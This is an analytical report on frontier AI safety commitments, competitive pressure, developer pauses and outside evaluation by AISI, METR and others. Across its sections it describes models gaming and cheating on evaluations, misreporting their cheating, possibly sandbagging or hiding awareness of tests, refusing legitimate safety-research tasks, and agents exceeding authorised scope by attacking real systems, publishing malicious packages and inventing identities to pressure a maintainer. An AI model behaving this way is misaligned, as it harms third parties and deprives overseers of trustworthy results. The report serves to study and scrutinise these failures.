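Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem. It said the situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

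Anthropic itself gave competition as its reason for withdrawing the promise, which is unusually direct evidence that rivals affect a developer's safety commitments. It is weaker evidence that Anthropic now does less safety work, since the company may still be doing what it had promised. The new policy also added some requirements, including regular public reports on the risks of Anthropic's models.

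Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It commits to delaying development or deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. A model is highly capable, roughly, if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers or has helped to double the pace of AI progress.

- If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
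- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong argument of this kind, it will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment applies if a careless rival is close behind, which is when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too, but it does not promise to. It also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

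These clauses may soon matter in practice. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors it had met its threshold for automated AI research, "based on what we expect from future models". The day before, Anthropic had published its assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this conclusion uncertain. Whether Anthropic must now delay anything depends largely on its own opinion of its competitors.

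Anthropic's policy makes it harder for the company to use rivals as an excuse for taking risks. If Anthropic decides that the industry is imposing a high risk but goes ahead partly because others are doing so, it must publish an analysis of how its models and protections compare with theirs. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and a separate trust must approve the risk report, instead of only the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy.

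OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The company could adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and to publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some concluded that no developer's safety commitments are worth much. As a result, developers that might have agreed to test if their rivals did too now have less reason to believe one another.

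In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI, under pressure to stay ahead, was giving testers days for work that had previously taken months. But a developer may also test less often in order to test more thoroughly. In October 2024 Anthropic moved from a comprehensive assessment at least every three months to one every six, because the shorter interval had led its teams to favor frequent tests over thorough ones.

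### Pauses, delays and a shelved release

In 2026 developers repeatedly accepted delays that one would expect competition to discourage. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after an agent in training got around its network restrictions, OpenAI announced a much wider pause that covered training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported.

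Later that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The shelved release is the hardest of these cases to reconcile with the argument. OpenAI's leadership gave up a planned release because of bad news that the company's own staff had produced, only days after Anthropic had launched a competing model. The August pause is easier to reconcile. OpenAI's agents had already harmed another company in public, so carrying on as before would have hurt OpenAI too.

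Anthropic has also accepted delays. It held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". It then postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights. The company moved dozens of technical staff to safety-related work and was moving more than 100 others. It plans to wait longer if the improvements are not good enough by January.

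Amodei said no safety incident had caused this delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

Tech Trenches is sceptical, mainly because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or can check when pretraining starts. Anthropic also continued its smaller-scale research and released new models in September and November. Still, the delay is probably real, because the company had already disclosed it in the October prospectus, where a false statement could have legal consequences. Outsiders will find it harder to judge how much the delay hurt Anthropic.

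Amodei uses the idea of a "race to the top" to explain why such caution can benefit a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new employees who joined because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This gives developers a selfish reason to be careful, but it works best for practices that job candidates can see, and few candidates will know whether a company ran its last set of tests properly.

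Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he discusses two lists that make the company hard to characterise. Amodei's list of costly choices includes very strict biology filters and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. A critic's list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research and the abandoned pause pledge.

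Customers can also reward safety. A company that loses its live database to an AI agent bears that loss itself, so it has a strong reason to choose a more reliable agent next time. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned investors that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and results. In the two-developer example, customers who made testing worth an extra 3 to the developer would have the same effect as the penalty of 3.

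However, customers mostly pay to avoid harm to themselves. A bank has little reason to pay more for a model that strangers cannot use to design a pathogen. A drug company might even pay less for such a model if its safeguards also block some of the company's legitimate research. The market therefore rewards reliability much more than protection against catastrophic misuse.

Anthropic's plans for a waiting period give some idea of how far a developer will go alone. It is trying out a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it will not use the model for research on making the next generation more capable, but safety and security research can go ahead. For legislation, Amodei proposes a wait of about 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer whose new model is a large advance. He calls the 14 days a first step, so the difference may partly reflect caution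 about an untested idea. The two-developer example would also predict this difference, because each developer would rather both test than both skip, and may support a rule that it would not follow alone.

In the cases on record, developers have accepted weeks or even months of delay despite competition. But competition has made at least one of them unwilling to promise an open-ended pause regardless of what its rivals do. The record probably makes developers look somewhat better than they are, because they announce their pauses and have no reason to announce the tests they never ran.

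### Which safety work belongs outside

Even if developers do too little safety work, outsiders do not necessarily have to do it. Governments could penalise developers for skipping checks, for example, or a company could give more power to people inside it who do not profit from a release.

Anthropic has tried the second approach. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the public benefit. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect a majority of its directors. But according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The trustees also depend on Anthropic's staff for much of their information.

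The main objection to moving safety work outside AI companies is that insiders are better placed to do it. They have the models, the computing power and far more staff, and they can fix a problem within hours of finding it. Anthropic has some evidence for this from its search for jailbreaks. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for attacking the company's own filters against biological weapons. Over nearly five months in 2026, Anthropic compared this system with its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the jailbreaks they discover. The goal was for the system to match or beat the hundreds of outside participants combined, and Anthropic said in October that it had met this goal.

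If that is right, outsiders may add less by searching for ordinary jailbreaks than they used to. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result. An outside evaluator could check the comparison with much less work than repeating the search would take.

The objection is strong for some tasks and weak for others. Insiders have the advantage when a task requires changing the system or reacting quickly. Outsiders have it when a bad result would be costly for the developer to report. Many tasks have both features, and for those the two groups need to work together:

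| Task | Who should do it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how a model is trained | Insiders | Only the developer can change the model |
| Responding to alarms from monitors | Insiders | A delay of hours may be too long |
| Confirming that promised tests or delays happened | Outsiders | The developer benefits from a favourable answer |
| Judging whether the evidence supports a release | Outsiders, as well as the developer | The developer loses sales if the answer is no |
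| Comparing the precautions of rival developers | Outsiders | Rivals will not show each other their confidential records |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Both | The developer supplies the model without its safeguards, and outsiders choose some of the tests |
| Attacking filters and monitors | Both | Insiders know the design, while outsiders may try what the designers overlooked |
| Investigating a serious incident | Both | The developer contains it and preserves the records, but has reason to play down its own mistakes |

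Outsiders can still check the tasks that a company's own staff should do. For example, outsiders cannot answer an alarm in the middle of the night, but they can examine the records later to see how long the staff took to respond.

Comparing rival developers may be the most neglected item in the table. Both of Anthropic's commitments to delay depend on what its competitors are doing, and Anthropic cannot inspect their systems. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Such an evaluator could, if both companies allowed it, confirm in general terms that each had completed certain tests, without revealing how either company's models work. Each developer would then have more reason to keep a promise that depends on what the other does. The evaluator could also check whether a delay like those Anthropic has committed to actually took place.

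In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether each case is adequate. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer decide whether its own models are safe enough, and in some cases the board and the trust must also approve.

An outside evaluator can report bad news without losing sales (though it may have conflicts of interest, especially if the developer pays it). But the developer still loses sales if it acts on the report. Unless customers, the public or a regulator respond to the finding, it doesn't change the developer's incentives. Amodei's proposed legislation would address this by letting the authorities block a model's release or further training when the model poses an unacceptable risk.

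## Testing a model from outside: what a result can show

A well-run test can prove that a model is able to do something dangerous. It is much harder to show that a model can't do it, or that a model with the ability will never use it. Anyone who acts on an outside evaluator's findings, including regulators, customers and the developer, needs to know these limits.

### How an outside test runs

The evaluator starts with a claim to test, because the rest of the setup depends on it. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes setups for three kinds of claim. To find out whether a model has some ability, the evaluator should use the strongest setup that a capable user could reasonably put together. To compare two models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test a safeguard, the evaluator should try the strongest attack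 that the relevant kind of attacker could carry out.

In November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could take over a well-defended company network without human help. OpenAI supplied a pre-release version, which AISI tested from 10 to 13 November, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. The safeguards against cyberattacks were off. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports OpenAI's response that it had released the model with stricter safeguards. AISI's result therefore concerns the model's ability and doesn't show what a member of the public could get the released version to do.

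The next step is to choose or build the tasks. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated network belonging to a fictional research company. AISI did not plant a route to the target, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route. The model had to obtain an administrator's credential from the research part of the network, and AISI gave it no hints.

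The evaluator also chooses a budget and a harness, the software that lets a model use tools, keep track of its progress and retry failed steps. These choices are a large part of elicitation and can determine whether an ability appears at all.

Zero Energy was simple to score because the model either submitted the right credential or did not. Many other tasks need a person or another model to judge the answer. Even when the check is automatic, someone should read the transcripts to see how the model reached its answer.

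Finally, the evaluator reports the result and the conditions behind it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the earlier GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that AISI devoted much of its report to caveats.

### Can, cannot and will not

One success shows that a model can do a task under the conditions of the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on capability, because the system can do at least this much. Repeated successes also show how reliably the model can do the task. If it succeeds in 12 runs out of 12, we can be 95% confident that its success rate on that task is at least 78%.

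Success on Zero Energy does not show that the model would succeed elsewhere. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security staff to respond to an attack. It was smaller than most real networks and used no cloud services. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the NCSC warning that the results do not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation.

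GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are harder to interpret. Perhaps it cannot break into a network like this one, or perhaps a better harness, a larger budget or an occasional hint from an expert would have been enough. To support the claim that a model cannot do something, evaluators have to show that they tried hard enough, and ideally that more effort no longer improved the results. Developers rely on this claim whenever they release a model without their strongest safeguards. The claim that safeguards work has the same weakness, because it means that attackers cannot get past them.

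A claim that a model will not do something covers every situation the model may meet, including those nobody has thought of. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. It found no confirmed sabotage, but two of the models, both from Anthropic, frequently refused to engage with safety-relevant research tasks. A refusal reveals little about what a model would do if it accepted the task. OpenAI's playbook does not settle how outsiders should evaluate claims about misalignment.

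### What 300 clean trials prove

Suppose an evaluator puts a model in 300 situations where it might misbehave, and it behaves well in all of them. Let *p* be the true rate of misbehaviour. If the trials are independent, the chance of a completely clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The evaluator then finds the rate at which a clean result would still occur 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

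If an evaluator runs 300 trials and sees no failures, they can say with 95% confidence that the model's true failure rate is at most about 1%. If the rate were any higher, fewer than one in twenty such tests would show no failures. When no trial fails, the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so 30 trials give a bound of about 10%, and a bound of 0.01% requires 30,000.

A 1% bound still allows a lot of harm. A model that misbehaves once in a thousand tasks has a 74% chance of passing all 300 trials. If customers then gave it a million tasks a day, it would misbehave about a thousand times a day.

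The bound also holds only for situations like those in the test. Testing 300 rewordings of one scenario is closer to testing a single situation 300 times than to sampling everything the model might encounter. A model that passes every trial may still behave very badly in a situation the testers left out.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems during a cybersecurity exercise in 2026, and the company admits that its pre-release testing had not revealed misalignment this severe. It had never tried an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. When Anthropic built one afterwards, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Clean trials in other situations would not have revealed this, however many Anthropic ran.

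### Weak elicitation

A test with a small token budget can miss much of what a model can do. In one AISI study that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on simulated networks by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73.1 million tokens. A limit of 10 million would have stopped that run less than a seventh of the way through, and AISI would have recorded a failure.

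The harness can affect a test result as much as the budget can. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long cybersecurity tasks when the harness condensed earlier material and kept what was relevant. An evaluator whose harness lacked this feature would have measured the harness's limits along with the model's.

OpenAI recommends that evaluators report the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. For example, if each attempt costs $50 and one in twenty works, an attacker pays about $1,000 per success. A 5% success rate sounds reassuring, but $1,000 may be a trivial sum for a criminal group. (These numbers are invented. AISI put the actual median cost of a successful Zero Energy run by GPT-6.2 Astra at $168.)

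How capable a model looks also depends on which tasks the evaluator picks. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in every completed run, but *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the commercial security-testing firm Irregular, reports that the model left most of the medium and hard challenges in another test unsolved. Irregular uses real software and hardware for that test and plants no weaknesses in them.

Refusals can lower a score, and so can tasks that are impossible because a file is missing or the scoring is wrong. Scores can also be too high if the answers appeared in the model's training data or the model can look them up during the test.

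### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave differently in each. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for one form of this, sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. It put the model in a situation where high scores might lead the developer to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly. But according to OpenAI, the model's written reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of these samples, and in none of the comparison samples. The correct answers are still evidence against sandbagging, but weaker evidence than they would be without those signs.

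Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Apollo found GPT-5.6 Sol far less likely than the previous model to write that it was being tested. The model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised them without writing so. METR's evaluation gives some reason to suspect the second explanation, because METR saw a good deal of reasoning about the evaluation environment.

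Evaluators can try to make their tests more realistic, but models are good at finding clues. In April 2026 AISI reported on an agent it had placed in a sealed test environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

A model may also behave worse in a test if it concludes that nothing it does there is real. Anthropic ran a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. They behaved harmfully roughly 30% of the time, and each time they had first stated that the environment was simulated. Because they were right, the test does not settle what they would do in the real world.

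However, Mythos 5 had also repeatedly written that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but acted in much the same way. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic at first took the model's statements at face value and blamed the incident mostly on operational failures, but later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

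Researchers still see some value in testing. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside the specific setting of a test, but he thinks there is now pretty strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not doing so for some long-term goal beyond it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three time horizons

In June 2026, METR got three very different estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability because the model cheated frequently, and METR considered none of them robust. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for a task that the model completes half the time. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task rules out. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

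METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counts cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable |

The way an evaluator counts cheating can greatly change a result. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solving four honestly, failing three honestly and cheating on three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator leaves those tasks out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is therefore shorter than these tasks under the first method and longer under the other two.

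None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success rewards the model for finding a flaw in the test. Excluding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

For an earlier model, GPT-5.4, the correction was easier to make. According to OpenAI's playbook, METR's estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after people reviewed the apparent successes and disqualified those that came from cheating.

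Cheating is also common outside METR's tests. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model in a study of cybersecurity tests tried to cheat. The study ran each of five models 475 times, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of its runs. AISI's reported rates are lower bounds, because its automated monitor may have missed some attempts. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less than others, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter a lot.

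When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention the cheating either. AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result. This takes time that evaluators may not have. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that they often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release.

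METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed GPT-5.6 Sol's bad behaviour and told METR about it. A future model that seemed to behave much better could worry METR more, because it might only be hiding more of its bad behaviour.

### What outside testers have found

Most of the problems outsiders have found are proof that something can go wrong. The doubts about clean results don't apply to these findings, because a vulnerability exists even if the tester could have found more.

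In July 2025 the American institute, then called CAISI, tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. It found two new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that under certain circumstances they could have let a sophisticated attacker control the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. (CyberScoop attributes this first opinion to OpenAI's engineers.) After more work, CAISI got an attack to succeed about half the time, which showed that the first judgment about what attackers could not do was wrong. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it.

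From May to August 2025, AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. It had unusually deep access, including to safeguards that OpenAI had not made public, and submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI changed its software, its policy enforcement and the training of some filters, and AISI then tested again. By the end, AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger. It could still find attacks that worked across many requests, but finding them took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they found one.

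AISI has seen a similar trend elsewhere. Its testers took minutes to find a jailbreak of this general kind in one model generation and several hours in a later one, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* (December 2025). Every system AISI had tested remained vulnerable to some form of bypass. The need for several hours of expert work is a real obstacle for a casual user, but a determined group with the right skills could still do that work.

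AISI's 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra examined the model's behaviour rather than its safeguards. The institute gave the model security exercises in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber filters off, and checked whether it attacked anything outside the permitted targets. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply chain attack, which tampers with software that other people install, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) adds that the model still did this occasionally after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local systems were in scope.

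Unlike the two older models, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply to use its best judgment, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's own tests had given the opposite result. In those tests, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the software security company Socket. Socket points out that OpenAI's launch announcement left out the less favourable independent findings, although the system card described them.

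Both sets of results could be correct, because they come from different situations. A reader who had only OpenAI's figures would have concluded that the new model was much better at staying within its limits, but in AISI's simulation it was much worse. On 9 September OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

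AISI's result also has limits, mainly that GPT-6 Astra may have acted differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. AISI also used information from earlier incidents to design the test. It considers this method useful, but says nobody yet knows how to find kinds of failure that no previous model has shown.

### When the test itself causes harm

To measure what a model can do, evaluators often remove its safeguards and tell it to attack something. If the test environment has a flaw, the model may attack something real, as several models did in 2026.

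Four of the incidents involved Anthropic's models, in tests built by a single outside partner. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because the names were similar, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had done something similar in January, but Anthropic's first search missed the incident, and the company found it only in August.

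The same kind of error affected OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular was testing the company's models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, so a model broke into the real website. Irregular also told OpenAI about related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment.

AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models in July. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

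Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs. The other five models had no incidents, but they had only 44 runs between them. If AISI divided those evenly, each model had about nine, and nine runs without an incident are consistent with a true rate as high as 28%.

AISI gives several reasons for what happened. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it seem impossible without breaking the rules, although agents also behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people. One agent concluded that the public website it was using was probably real, yet treated the developers there as part of the exercise, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

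The software developer Simon Willison found the outcome entirely unsurprising because AISI had switched off the filters and let the agents use the open internet. AISI largely concedes this. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as they became more capable. It contained the incident within about an hour of noticing it, but the activity had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because the test itself was not being monitored.

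Evaluators are also targets for human attackers because they have access to valuable models. METR's *Updates* records that attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

The incidents led to changes at both the developers and the evaluators. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation. It is also introducing monitors that can block an agent's actions during a run, and checks that each task has a permitted solution. Anthropic has set requirements that outside partners must meet before they run unreleased models without cyber safeguards. In August, Irregular began writing a guide to containment, and OpenAI promised to review how it agrees on the scope, isolation and monitoring of outside tests and on when to stop them.

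These precautions may cause a test to underestimate what the model can do, because an agent without internet access cannot look up a technique or download a tool as a real attacker would. Evaluators can partly compensate by supplying tools in advance, but only if they guess which ones the model would use.

AISI ran Zero Energy offline and separately monitored the models to keep them within the limits of the test, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. AISI's review of the setup still missed the configuration error that gave the models extra access. This time the error affected only the result, because the network wasn't connected to any real systems.

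## Reviewing a developer's safety argument and investigating incidents

Outsiders can also learn about a model's risks without testing it. They can check a developer's written reasoning for why it considers the risks acceptable, and they can investigate what a model did and why after something goes wrong. METR has done both, mostly at Anthropic and OpenAI.

A developer may write a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting, or a risk report, which gives an argued estimate of the risks from its models. METR breaks the argument into claims and asks whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly, whether the evidence supports each claim, and whether METR agrees with the claim after considering everything else. A weak argument can have a correct conclusion, so a reviewer may reject the reasoning and still agree with the claim.

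### METR's first two reviews of Anthropic

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would take misaligned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. They judged the risk to be very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published the report in October 2025 as practice for obligations that its safety policy might later impose.

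METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) appeared on the same day. METR had read unredacted drafts and obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. It agreed that the risk was low and thought Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance.

METR's main disagreement with Anthropic was about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 could not conceal its reasoning on complex tasks, which would make it easier for monitors to catch a model planning sabotage. METR doubted that this held for simple thoughts, such as noticing that a situation is a test. It also thought that a model could in theory act on misaligned "instincts" that the evaluations did not reveal, but considered this unlikely, partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

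In March 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the same kind of claim about Claude Opus 4.6 and again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions. Its biggest concern was that the model might have behaved well in Anthropic's alignment tests because it recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, so they could have missed more.

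METR said it was more confident because Opus 4.6 had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. This evidence depends on the developer noticing incidents, and it now looks weaker because Anthropic did not discover until August that an early version of the model had acted against real systems in January. That incident did not happen in public use and might not have changed METR's verdict.

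### The May 2026 review

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is the most critical of the reviews. Anthropic had claimed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. Its argument had three steps:

1. Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate AI research and is not close to doing so.
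2. AI research is an early proxy for other fields, so a model that cannot automate it is unlikely to automate dangerous research elsewhere.
3. The risk from automated research is therefore very low.

METR found a significant problem with each step.

For the first step, Anthropic could no longer rely on most of its tests of autonomy, because its models already scored near the top of them, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was 45%, so even a unanimous answer of "unlikely" could not have shown that the chance was very low.

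Five of the 16 survey participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

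METR saw only summaries of these follow-up conversations. It had no reason to think Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, but it pointed out that people may feel more pressure in a conversation than in a survey. Anthropic also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. If any of the other 11 had misread the question in a way that made the risk look lower, the follow-up would not have caught it.

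The wording may also have influenced the answers, since one heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's randomised trials with programmers had made METR sceptical that people can accurately judge how much AI affects their work.

METR thought the second step was probably right, but Anthropic had not explicitly argued for it. It could, for example, have compared AI with human experts in several fields to find out whether AI research comes first.

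The third step ignored partial automation. Suppose AI systems did all the engineering, ran every experiment and analysed the results, while humans only chose the overall direction. Research would not be fully automated, but AI could still progress much faster, with many of the dangers of full automation.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low, mostly for reasons that were not in Anthropic's report. METR had done its own evaluation of the model, and in months of public use nobody had credibly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. METR wrote that it would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had had to rely on the original report alone. Its review therefore supports both Anthropic's conclusion and the criticism that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate.

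METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements in March and a draft in April. Anthropic responded with more details about the survey, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement about the participants. So METR published two versions of its review in May, one of the report as received and one that assumed the expected corrections. The corrections removed one significant issue and one minor one, but they did not affect the 50% option or the gaps in the argument, so METR's verdict stayed the same.

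METR recommended that future surveys include more people, use neutral wording and offer an answer such as "below 1%". It also suggested that Anthropic track more direct signs of faster progress, such as gains in the efficiency of its algorithms.

### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic's next risk report, published in August 2026, was 186 pages long. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but was less confident in it.

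In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the first of these claims for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight, and it drew only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic reviewed the text before publication, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during that process.

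A reviewer who sees only the developer's report is also likely to miss what the developer missed. According to rud.is, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier for chemical and biological misuse and revised a past risk rating as a result. METR had not reviewed the chemical and biological sections of the previous report. Even if it had, it could hardly have found the gap by checking Anthropic's reasoning.

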